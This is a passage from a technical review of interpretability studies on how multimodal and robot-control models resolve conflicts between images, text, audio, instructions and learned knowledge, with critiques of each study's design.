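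The selected heads matter more than random heads from the same layers, but they could carry most of the information from the photo and text without determining which one the model follows. The patching test can't rule this out, because a head that only carries the photo's answer would also raise the margin when its output comes from a photo-only run.

For cases where the sources might agree, Pan and colleagues added a separate conflict detector. It runs the model once on each source and flags a conflict when the cosine similarity between the scores for the most probable words is low. On 200 examples in two versions each, it correctly classified 83% of the conflicting versions and 74% of the agreeing ones. This explicit comparison takes place outside the network, so it doesn't show whether the selected heads do anything similar.

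### When the picture contradicts learned knowledge

A picture can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and having them continue sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, adding the picture lowered the probability of "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised that of "sun" to 26%.

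For each example, Ortu and colleagues compared the model's scores for two words, one that fits common knowledge and one that fits the picture. They kept only examples where the knowledge word scored higher without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT. When they added the picture, the knowledge word still scored higher in 27% of these examples.

They applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual components at the final position. Attention layers mostly favoured the picture's word and feed-forward layers the knowledge word, which fits the view that feed-forward layers store facts. They then selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured knowledge. Most of these heads were in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the knowledge heads.

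To test whether these heads affect the choice, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the picture heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ and the knowledge heads' attention to text by 1 + λ. This raised the share of examples in which the model favored the knowledge word to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma3-12B. The paper gives two different starting shares for Gemma3-12B, 24% and 18%. With negative λ, the share in LLaVA-NeXT fell to 16%. Changing 100 random heads had no clear effect.

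These figures overstate how fully the intervention restores the model's knowledge. At λ = 3, the end of the range, the intervention multiplies the picture heads' attention by −2, so they push against the image. The knowledge word's average rank among all possible next words also worsened from 3 to 31 in LLaVA-NeXT. It usually ranked above the picture's word, but many other words now ranked above both.

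Ortu and colleagues argue that the picture heads are specific to conflicts. When they set these heads' attention to the image to zero, accuracy on POPE, which asks whether objects are present in photos, stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma3. Without an image, both models scored 50%. The heads are not essential for such questions, but they may still normally help to answer them, with other heads compensating when these are blocked. The control also used λ = 1, which is weaker than the intervention at the end of the range.

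The heads are fairly stable across datasets. With pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, 13 of LLaVA-NeXT's 20 picture heads were the same as before. They also attend to the relevant part of the picture. In 20 test images, Gemma3's picture heads typically gave patches on the unusual object 4.4 times as much attention as the background, while random heads gave both about the same amount.

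The heads may be detecting contradictions, or the words "howling at the" may simply direct their attention to whatever the wolf is howling at. Showing the same model a wolf under an ordinary moon would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads attend to the moon just as strongly, they are responding to the wording rather than to a contradiction.

### How the effects compare

| Source | Conflict | Where the intervention acts | Heads | Examples of effects |
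|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Photo and caption | Final position, layers 11 to 19 of 28 | 1 | Router head: CIFAR-10 image reports from 34.5% to 44.5% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Photo and text | Instruction words, deep layers | 30 or 40 | Instructions followed: from 100% to about 40%, or from 0% to about 60% |
| Pan and colleagues | Photo and text | All positions | 30 | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers matching the image from 47.3% to 79.5%, or matching the text from 42.2% to 86.8% |
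| Ortu and colleagues | Picture and learned knowledge | Final position, mostly last layers | 40 | Knowledge word ahead: from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT, and from 18% or 24% to 83% in Gemma3 |

The studies change different numbers of heads by different amounts, so we can't tell from the effect sizes which heads matter most. The locations are also hard to compare, because each method can find heads only at the positions it examines. Three of the studies include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a simple next step would be to check whether they list the same heads.

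### Choosing without comparing

Changing a head's output can change which source the model follows even if the head doesn't compare the sources. Suppose one head adds 2 points to the score for "dog" because the photo shows a dog, and another adds 3 points to "cat" because the caption contains that word. The model answers "cat". Doubling the first head's output gives "dog" 4 points and changes the answer to "dog". The first head would therefore count as an image promotion head, even though it doesn't compare the photo with the caption, since its output would be the same if the caption said "dog".

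A router head needs information about the request, since it favors the image-based answer in one prompt and the caption-based answer in another. But it can use the request to favor a source without comparing the two sources. It may not process the photo's content at all. If it only copied the word "image" or "caption" from the question to the final position, amplifying it would still strengthen the request and improve both kinds of answer.

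To test this for L11H14, one could copy its output between two prompts with the same photo and caption but different requests. If that output carries the request, the model should switch to the other source, and copying the output from a prompt with the same request but a different photo and caption should have little effect.

Researchers would also need matching pairs to distinguish amplification from comparison. Hua and colleagues scaled the heads only on mismatched pairs. Researchers could silence a head on both kinds of pair, then apply the three probes to the later layers. If the head carries the photo's content, silencing it should weaken the image probe and perhaps the consistency probe. If the head compares the sources, the consistency probe should fail while both label probes remain accurate. The result would be inconclusive if all three probes stayed accurate, because another head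 might make the same comparison.

Even a head that passed this test might not affect the choice. Pan and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which detecting a conflict and resolving it showed different patterns across layers. Researchers could test whether detection affects resolution by altering the consistency signal while keeping the photo, caption and request the same. If the model still chose the same source, its choice would not depend on the comparison.

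## Video, sound and a false question: mismatches detected but not reported

When Hua and colleagues paired photos with wrong captions, the prompt named the source that the model had to report. A question can also contain a false claim that the model isn't told to check. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Senses Wide Shut* with models that process video, sound and text together. In one film clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The question is what colour dress the woman in the doorway is wearing at that moment. One version of the question correctly describes the polo shirt as maroon, and the other describes it as blue.

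The dress is red either way, so a model can answer "red" without noticing the error. But the options also include "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and the same statement about the audio detail. For the blue shirt, the only correct answer is the one that rejects the visual detail.

Nguyen and colleagues used 500 clips of one to five minutes, each with four questions. Two questions were about something visible, one with a true premise and one with a false premise, and two were about something audible, split the same way. For the clip with the maroon shirt, the false audio premise describes a delicate string melody as a loud drumbeat. A language model wrote the questions from descriptions of the clips, and the researchers checked all 2,000 against the clips and corrected 63.

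### How often models reject a false premise

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from eight open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | True visual premise | True audio premise | False visual premise | False audio premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (range) | 56.6–75.4 | 54.2–71.6 | 6.6–16.2 | 0.0–6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

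Random choice among the six options would catch 16.7% of the false premises, so the seven models avoid the rejection options. Four of them never chose the option that rejects the audio premise, which was always listed last. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the options, these four caught between 1.7% and 15.9% of the false audio premises.

Qwen3-Omni and Gemini reject far more false premises, but they also correctly answer fewer questions with true premises. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false premises, was 61.6% for Gemini, 45.9% for Qwen3-Omni and between 31.6% and 38.4% for the others.

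Asking directly whether the visual description was true hardly helped. The eight open models' accuracy, averaged over true and false premises, was between 50.1% and 60.6%, where guessing would score 50%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, Qwen2.5-Omni flagged 92.2% of the false visual premises but accepted only 17.6% of the true ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is hard to fix by changing the prompt, but a simple warning helped Qwen2.5-Omni, raising the share of false visual premises it caught from 16.0% to 40.8%, though its accuracy on true ones fell from 64.4% to 58.4%.

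Competition between picture and sound explains some of the errors. Three models caught 5 to 6 percentage points more of the false visual premises when the soundtrack was removed, and Qwen3-Omni caught 14.4 points more of the false audio premises when the video was removed. But MiniCPM-o did worse when either was missing, and other models' results hardly changed.

### What the wording gives away

To test whether the models encode the mismatch internally, Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on the states at the last position of the prompt. At the best layer, the probes for false visual premises were 76.5% to 86.0% accurate, excluding one unusual model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Most of these models had rejection rates of at most 16.2%, so there seems to be a large gap between what the models represent and what they report.

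But a classifier that received only the questions reached 73.4%. It used TF-IDF, which describes a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the other texts. It can't check the shirt's colour against the clip, so it must rely on differences between the words in true premises, which come from the clips, and those in false ones, which the question-writing model invented. In the three visual examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, the true colours are maroon, yellow and brown, but the false colour is always blue. Their instructions to the question-writing model also gave the example of changing a red jacket to a blue one. A probe could do fairly well by learning to associate "blue" with false premises.

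The figures of 76.5% to 86.0% are also hard to compare with the baseline because the probes' data contained two true premises for every false one. Always predicting "true" would score 66.7%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with equal numbers, and tried to remove what the probe could learn from the wording. They represented each question with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and trained a linear map from the model's states to these vectors. They then removed the directions that the map used:

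h_rest = h − V Vᵀ h,

where h is the state and the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span everything the map reads. If the map read only the first number of a state (3, 4), for example, the remainder would be (0, 4). A new probe then had to work with the remainder.

| Classifier | Visual premises | Audio premises |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's states | 78.8–83.4% | 66.7–70.4% |
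| Probe after removing text directions | 76.7–80.7% | 65.0–69.5% |
| TF-IDF, question only | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Sentence-BERT, question only | 66.8% | 57.3% |

After the removal, the probes still beat TF-IDF by about 3 to 7 points on visual premises. On audio premises, they fall below TF-IDF in all seven models even before the removal, so they provide no evidence of an audio mismatch signal beyond what the wording could supply. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the audio evidence is weaker. They also note that the audio premises are more abstract, often describing a style of music instead of a colour, which may make them harder to check.

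Even the visual margin is inconclusive, because the procedure removed only what a linear map to Sentence-BERT's vectors could capture. TF-IDF's higher accuracy shows that the wording contains further clues. The language models may also be better than either classifier at detecting premises that sound implausible.

Probes on Baichuan-Omni-1.5 reached a misleadingly high score of nearly 100% at layer 2. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to raw output from the image and audio encoders, but the true and false questions come with the same clip, so the encoders' output alone can't distinguish them.

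The design has only two of the four combinations of clip and question needed to measure an interaction. The clip always shows a maroon shirt, and only the question changes. If the design added a clip edited to show a blue shirt, "maroon" and "blue" would each be true of one clip and false of the other, so the word alone would not reveal the answer. Hua and colleagues' consistency probe comes closer to this test because its captions use the same labels for matching and mismatched pairs.

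The signal the probes detect weakens towards the output. In six models, the accuracy of a probe trained on visual and audio premises together fell from 70–72% in the middle layers to 63–66% in the last. Some of the signal still reaches the answer scores. In the seven models that rarely reject premises, the correct rejection was the second choice for 23.0% of the questions with false premises, while the same option came second for 15.2% of the matching questions with true premises.

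### Feeding the signal into the answer

Nguyen and colleagues next used a probe to correct the models' answers. They trained a small network on 500 of the questions to estimate the probability that a premise is false. The correction raises the scores of both rejection options by

boost = σ(γ(q − α)) · (sΔ + δ).

q is the estimated probability or its square, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Δ is the best ordinary answer's score minus the best rejection's score, and the remaining symbols are settings chosen for each model. Suppose "red" has a score of 10 and the visual rejection a score of 4, so Δ is 6. With γ = 2, α = 0.5, s = 1 and δ = 5, a probability of 1 adds about 8 to the rejection's score, raising it to about 12 and above "red", while a probability of 0 adds only about 3, leaving "red" ahead. A further term corrects for a model's general preference for one rejection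 over the other.

When Nguyen and colleagues limited each model's loss of accuracy on true premises to 3 points, the correction raised balanced accuracy on the other 1,500 questions by an average of 9.9 points. Without this limit, the gain was 15.0 points. They also report a gain of 15.9 points with a limit of 10, although adding a limit can't improve the best available result on the same data. The figures may therefore come from slightly different procedures and are less exact than they look.

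Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' states contain a mismatch signal that can improve their answers, but the wording of the questions could produce the same gain. The probes used for the correction, except Baichuan's, were 70.2% to 72.3% accurate, about the same as the classifier that saw only the questions. Repeating the correction with that classifier would show how much of the gain requires the clip. The gain is also a poor measure of the signal's quality, because Baichuan had by far the most accurate probe, at 97.0%, but the smallest gain, 6.7 points.

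Even if the signal comes from the clip, the model may not have made the comparison. Its state could contain "maroon" from the video and "blue" from the question without recording that they conflict. The network used for the correction has a hidden layer, so it could in principle compare the two itself. It probably couldn't learn to do this in general from only 500 training questions about many kinds of detail, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

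The correction also changes the answer scores directly, bypassing the model's later layers. A better test would add the probe's direction to the state in a middle layer, as Lepori and colleagues did with the "different" direction in CLIP. If the model then rejected a true premise, that would show that its later layers can use the signal. The rejection would also have to be specific, since a vector that merely disrupted the model might have a similar effect.

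### Tracing sound into the text

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) applied patching to five models that take in sound and text but no video. The models had to identify an animal, an emotion, a speaker's gender or a language from a recording, choosing from options listed in the prompt. The researchers replaced the recording with silence, then restored states from the run with the original sound. They measured the effect with the restoration score, which they call the recovery rate.

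Chen, Huang and Lee first restored all text positions at one layer. In the two DeSTA models, the score rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero until about layer 18, then rose sharply. Voxtral's score peaked earlier than the others. They conclude that the Qwen models process sound and text separately through most of their layers. But when the text positions are restored at an early layer, later layers can still bring in information from the silent recording, which may overwrite what was restored. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the text positions held no information from the sound.

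Next, they restored one text position at a time. The final position scored highest, and they interpret it as a bottleneck. Its high score is unsurprising in the deepest layers, because the final position's last state determines the next word.

The words that list the options are more relevant to comparison. Restoring these positions in the middle layers brought back part of the answer for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. The model may check the recording against each option there, as Qwen3-VL might do with a list of shapes, or the positions may just store what the recording contains. Using a second recording instead of silence would help separate these explanations. If the state at each option records only whether the sound matches it, copying the state at "dog" from a run with barking into one with meowing should favour "dog", and copying the state at "cat"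 in the other direction should favour "cat".

### Where sound and picture meet

Models that also process video have to relate three streams. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) traced these streams through Qwen2.5-Omni-3B using knockouts in windows of seven layers. The model receives alternating short blocks of video and sound tokens, followed by the question, so each block can draw on earlier blocks of the other kind.

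Blocking attention between sound and video had its main effect in the early-to-middle layers. The effect was large for questions that require matching speech with events in the picture, such as what a man in a blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket, and small for questions that the model could answer from the picture alone. In the middle layers, information from both streams moved to the question positions, and it later moved from there to the final position. This is the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found for some questions about pictures.

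Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, reached a different conclusion about the same model. They asked it to describe 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack from another clip. A second model scored how well each description covered the sounds. The score fell from 60% for matching clips to 23% for swapped ones. When they prevented the generated words from attending to the video in deeper layers, the descriptions of the swapped sounds improved. They concluded from this that deep layers favour the picture and suppress the sound.

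They also applied the logit lens to the audio positions and found words for the sounds, such as "drill" and "keyboard". A second model scored these words at 61.4% for how well they covered the sounds in the clip. The gap between 61.4% and 23% suggests that the model detects sounds that it doesn't report, but the two scores come from different tests. A collection of words from many positions has more chances to include the right sound than a short description does. The words also emerged mainly in the last five layers, which leaves little computation to carry them into the output.

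Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested whether the deep layers were as important as attention weights in both studies suggested. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the final position's attention to the video rose sharply. Most of it went to a few tokens with unusually large internal values, which attract attention without supplying useful information. When they blocked all text tokens from attending to video and sound from that layer onwards, accuracy on four-option questions went from 42.24% to 42.52%.

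This doesn't refute the finding about swapped soundtracks. A single answer letter may need less information from the deep layers than a full description, and a misleading picture may have effects there that don't appear when picture and sound agree. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also ran their knockouts only on questions the model had answered correctly. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of audio-language models, explains that researchers do this because the effect of a knockout is hard to interpret when the model is already wrong. But this selection leaves out failures where a model misses or ignores a conflict.

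### Following the right source without detecting a match

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can make a model follow the source it is asked about. They selected 658 clips in which a visible object makes the sound, such as a ringing church bell, and made a second version of each with a different sound. For each version, they asked what the picture showed and what the soundtrack contained. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 13,277 other clips, most of them with swapped sound. The table shows accuracy in percent.

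| Model | Picture, matching | Picture, swapped | Sound, matching | Sound, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.90 | 95.28 | 60.37 | 24.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68 | 58.72 | 46.60 | 25.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 94.68 | 94.37 | 88.14 | 79.79 |

The training greatly improved arbitration and made the model less likely to infer the sound from the picture. With the soundtrack silenced, the original model named the expected sound in 54.39% of cases, and the trained model did so in 16.17%.

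The improvement did not extend to comparing picture and sound. On a separate test of whether the two match, the model scored 49.57% both before and after fine-tuning, about the same as guessing. A model can therefore learn to report either one on request without learning to tell whether they agree.

Misleading text also remained a problem. Adding a false caption to matching clips lowered the original model's accuracy from 76.68% to 37.81% on questions about the picture and from 46.60% to 11.98% on questions about the sound. With the false caption, the fine-tuned model still scored 91.88% on the picture, but its accuracy on the sound fell from 88.14% to 28.63%.

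### When false text comes before the image

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) varied when a model receives a false sentence about an image. They used 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote sentences that supported the ordinary expectation instead of the picture. Another model graded the answers.

GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with only the image and the question. Adding the false sentence lowered this to 7.9%, even with instructions to prioritize the image. Lai and Huang then split the task into two calls. In the first, the model described the relevant part of the image without seeing the false sentence. In the second, it chose an answer using the question, the sentence and its own description, with instructions to follow the description if the description contradicted the sentence and its confidence was above 0.7. Accuracy rose to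 84.2%.

Splitting the task and changing the instructions brought most of the improvement. In a control where the model saw the sentence in both calls, it scored 63.7%. Hiding the sentence during the first call added 20.5 points. The description alone, graded as an answer, scored only 49.7%. The second call may have helped by resolving the conflict or by turning a long description into a direct answer.

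Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the false sentence, scoring 52.3% in a single call, compared with 8.6% for the image alone. A true sentence lowered GPT-5.1's score from 26.3% to 17.8%. Lai and Huang had no separate human check of the true sentences, so errors in them may explain part of this drop.

GPT-5.1's score also depends on which model writes the false sentences. When GPT-4o wrote them for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% in a single call and 85.0% with the two-call method. The other three models in this test did better with a single call that included the false sentence than with two calls. GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% comes from one generator's sentences about unusual pictures, so it can't be used to estimate how often false text misleads the model in general.

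## Robot control models: how much the instruction counts against the camera

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands. Most are built on a pretrained vision-language model. In some, a separate action network, or action expert, generates the commands. The model usually plans a short series of movements, then plans the next from new images. An episode is one attempt at a task.

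Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied how much these models depend on the camera and how much on the instruction. Most of their tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. All ten tasks in the Goal suite take place in the same scene. The Object suite varies the object the robot must pick up, the Spatial suite varies where things are, and LIBERO-10 contains a mix of longer tasks.

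### Where the camera and the instruction can meet

| Model | Where image and instruction first meet | How they reach the motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2, a 32-layer language model | A small network converts Llama's output |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma, a vision-language model | An 18-layer action expert attends to PaliGemma layer by layer |
| X-VLA | Florence, a vision-language model | A 24-layer transformer uses Florence's output |
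| SmolVLA | SmolVLM2, a vision-language model | Every second layer of the action expert attends to SmolVLM2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Eagle, a vision-language model, followed by four more layers | Every second layer of a 16-layer action network attends to the result |
| ACT | Nowhere, because it takes no instruction | A transformer converts the images |

It is harder to tell from the code where these robot control models combine the image and the instruction than where LLaVA does. In OpenVLA-OFT and in X-VLA's Florence encoder, attention runs in both directions, so image positions can also take in information from the instruction. An action expert that can attend to both sets of positions can also combine their information.

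### The claim that vision dominates

In their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, Grant and colleagues concluded from more than 25,000 episodes with π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT that "vision completely dominates language". The full paper now covers all six models and more than 420,000 episodes.

Their main intervention, activation injection, extends patching to a whole episode. They recorded a model's states at chosen layers during one episode and inserted them, step by step, during another. In one experiment, they recorded π0.5 with the correct instruction, then ran it with an empty one while inserting PaliGemma's recorded states. The resulting movements had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original ones, compared with 0.775 without the injection. Inserting only the first layer's states gave 0.997. A similar injection in OpenVLA-OFT led to success in only 14% to 15% of episodes.

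Two other results supported the claim. According to the abstract, π0.5 succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one. A probe could still distinguish types of instruction with 99.3% accuracy, so Grant and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the instruction but doesn't use it.

Slight noise in the images made ACT fail every attempt at one task and 75% of attempts at another. But ACT takes no instruction, so these failures are not evidence of whether vision outweighs language.

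Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, replacing a layer's states with the autoencoder's reconstruction to see whether the robot still succeeded. In π0.5's action expert, average success fell only from 89.9% to 81.3% when the autoencoder processed each position separately. It fell to 3.3% when the autoencoder worked on the average over all positions, which erases the differences between early and late movements in the plan. Deleting single features associated with concepts such as "bowl" or "open" had no effect on success in 54% of cases in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. These tests show how much a model depends on single features, but not whether the information in them came from the camera or the instruction.

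### What the injected states contain

Grant and colleagues attribute the recovery in π0.5 to the visual pathway. But PaliGemma processes the instruction as well as the image, and the recorded episode had the correct instruction. Because the injection replaced a layer's full output, it also restored the instruction. We would therefore expect a similarity close to 1 whether the robot relies on the image, the instruction or both.

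The same problem affects an experiment with two instructions in one scene. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with one instruction while inserting states from a run with the other, and the robot followed the inserted states in 93.3% of cases. They count this as vision overriding language. But both runs started from the same scene and initially differed only in the instruction, so the result is better evidence that the inserted states carried the other instruction.

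In further experiments, states from a different task were inserted into layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert. On the Goal suite, the resulting movements resembled those of the source task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of 1,614 episodes. With random vectors of the same size, the figure was 48% of 100 episodes, which is about chance, so the effect depends on the content of the states.

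However, layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so these states largely determine the commands, whatever the camera shows. The expert turns random noise into a series of movements in several steps. Grant and colleagues found that when they inserted the states and used the same starting noise, the expert reproduced the recorded commands exactly.

This also limits what their test on a real robot arm shows. They moved an object by 10 to 15 centimetres and inserted states from an episode recorded before the move. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and its gripper closed on nothing. Without the inserted states, π0.5 reached for the object in its new place. The inserted states evidently encode a movement to fixed coordinates, but simply replaying the recorded movement would have the same effect, so the test doesn't show that the model normally ignores where the camera sees the object.

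### When the scene allows only one sensible action

Tests that remove the instruction have a different weakness. Suppose that whenever a bowl and a plate are on the table, the task is to put the bowl on the plate. A robot that ignores the instruction will do as well as one that follows it. Removing the instruction therefore doesn't hurt performance, whatever the network's architecture, and training does little to make the model use it.

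Information theory makes the limit exact. Let V be the scene, L the instruction and A the correct action. Once the scene is known, the instruction can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction itself:

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V).

The right-hand side is zero if each scene has only one instruction, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if each has ten equally likely instructions.

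An instruction may add little to what a robot model can do from the camera image. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. The model never saw an instruction, yet it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. This small difference is weak evidence of whether the second model would follow an instruction in a scene where it mattered.

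To check whether a robot uses the instruction, researchers can test it in one scene with several valid instructions, as in LIBERO's Goal suite. A robot that ignores the instruction and always performs the same task will succeed in at most one of the suite's ten tasks.

### One scene with ten instructions

The table shows success rates in percent from the full paper by Grant and colleagues. For π0.5, the success rates with the correct instruction come from a smaller batch than those with an empty instruction.

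| Model and suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| X-VLA, Object | 100 | 60 | 60–90 |
| X-VLA, Goal | 94 | 10 | 4–10 |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 93 | 70 | 50 |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, Object | 92.0 | 31.6 | – |
| π0.5, Goal | 90.0 | 5.8 | – |

OpenVLA-OFT shows the confound most clearly. In the Goal suite, its success without the correct instruction drops to 10%, the rate a robot that always did the same task would achieve, but it would appear to ignore language if tested only on the Object suite. The architecture is the same in both suites, so the difference must come from the tasks and what the model learned from them.

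The results for π0.5 contradict the ICLR abstract, in which an empty instruction made no significant difference. An earlier version of the full paper contains two success rates for π0.5 on the Goal suite with an empty instruction, 80.0% and 0%. The current figure of 5.8% comes from 500 episodes, and the paper doesn't explain the change. On the later evidence, π0.5 depends heavily on the instruction when the scene allows more than one task.

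Its score may drop to 31.6% on the Object suite because the scenes leave some doubt about which object to pick up, or because an empty instruction is so unlike the training data that it disrupts the model. X-VLA's results fit the second explanation, since some wrong instructions hurt performance less than an empty one.

A fall in success also doesn't show that the robot follows instructions. A robot given the wrong instruction may carry it out or merely become confused, and both count as failure at the original task. A stricter test checks whether the robot performs the task in the instruction it received.

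Grant and colleagues came close to this by replacing the instruction with an equally long string of meaningless function words. They edited the states in one layer of the vision-language part and counted how often the robot completed a chosen task. One edit inserted the average states from runs with the real instruction. Another added, at each position, the average difference between the states with the real instruction and those with the function words. The table shows successes on the Goal suite.

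| Condition | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | 12/150 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Real instruction | 139/150 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Inserted instruction states | 137/150 | – | – | – |
| Added difference | – | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Edit from another task | 2/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

When Grant and colleagues edited only the instruction positions in π0.5, the robot succeeded almost as often as with the real instruction. This strengthens the suspicion that the earlier injection worked because it restored the instruction. Adding a single direction at PaliGemma's layer 2 produced 113 successes out of 150, while a random direction of the same size produced 6.

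In π0.5, edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, but edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model reads the instruction early. Its action expert attends to PaliGemma at every layer, so a late edit can't change what the expert has already received from earlier layers. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image positions, because Florence spreads the instruction into them. OpenVLA-OFT followed the real instruction every time but barely responded to the edit, so the problem must be in the edit, not in the model's use of language.

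In these experiments, the edit supplied a goal where none was present. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction, which would be closer to how a model chooses between a photo and a caption that conflict.

However, when Grant and colleagues changed only the name of the object in π0.5's instruction, the arm's final position on the Goal suite did not differ significantly between names (180 episodes, p = 0.973). The model may treat the whole instruction as a label for a task it has learned. It could then still recognise the label after one noun changes, without matching that noun to an object in the picture.

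### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how changes in wording affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T with a 32-layer action network. They took 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

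They patched states from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the corrupted one, at each layer of the action network, and measured the change in the model's prediction error. During training, the network receives a mixture of noise x₀ and the demonstrated movement x₁,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and has to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. For example, if the noise is 0.2 and the movement 1.0, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.6 and the right prediction is 0.8. The error is the squared distance from that prediction.

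For most of the analysis, Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that Nikankin and colleagues applied to counting. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in both models, particularly at layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. In GR00T, language had most of its influence in roughly the first ten layers. The model's action network can attend to the instruction only at every fourth layer, and the internal states showed a matching four-layer pattern.

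The estimates are much more reliable for GR00T, where their correlation with the effects of real patching was 0.946, than for π0.5, where it was only 0.089. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates and real patching gave opposite signs. The signs are also hard to interpret, so the sizes of the effects are safer evidence than their direction. By the paper's formula, restoring a helpful state lowers the error and gives a negative value, yet Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that negative values in late layers may mean that the corruption helped.

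Replacing a noun with the name of an object absent from the scene affected GR00T about as little as replacing it with a synonym. The model may pay little attention to nouns, or the scene may already show which object to use. Wulff and Cangelosi did not run the control of testing several valid instructions in the same scene, and they acknowledge that LIBERO's limited scenes may make models look less sensitive to language than they are.

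The reversed directions come closest to that control. If there is a plate on each side, "the right plate" is as valid as "the left plate", and only the instruction determines which one the robot should use. That could be why these words had the largest effects. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never ran the robot, so the error would rise whether the model correctly aimed for the other plate or just became less accurate. They suggest using new targets for instructions whose meaning has changed. With a demonstration for each plate, the predictions of a model that follows the reversed instruction should move closer to the second demonstration and further from the first.

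## Expert networks and ensembles: outputs that are summed or voted on

Many systems run several networks side by side, then add up their outputs or count their votes. Neither step requires checking whether the outputs agree. In large models, the most common design of this kind is the mixture of experts. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1991 and lists many current multimodal models that use it, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5.

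In a transformer, a group of smaller networks, the experts, typically replaces a feed-forward layer. A gate gives each expert a weight, and the experts' combined output is

y(x) = Σ_i g_i(x) E_i(x),

where x is the representation at one token position, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. In a sparse mixture, the gate keeps only the few highest weights, and the other experts don't run at all. The model can therefore have many more parameters without a matching rise in computation.

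A standard gate calculates the weights from x alone, so it can't adjust them in response to disagreement between the experts' outputs. Later layers receive only the weighted sum, which may hide the disagreement. If two experts each have a weight of 0.5, outputs of 3 and −1 give a sum of 1, and so do outputs of 1 and 1. But if the experts write to different directions, with outputs (3, 0) and (0, −1), the sum is (1.5, −0.5), and a later layer can still read and compare both contributions.

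Multiplying the gate's weights by the experts' outputs can compare inputs, even though the gate doesn't compare the outputs. Suppose two experts receive only a photo, and the gate receives only a caption. The first expert outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and the second does the reverse. The gate selects the first expert if the caption is "dog" and the second if it is "cat". The result is 1 for both matching pairs and 0 for both mismatched pairs, so the interaction term is 2.

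### Averages, votes and spread

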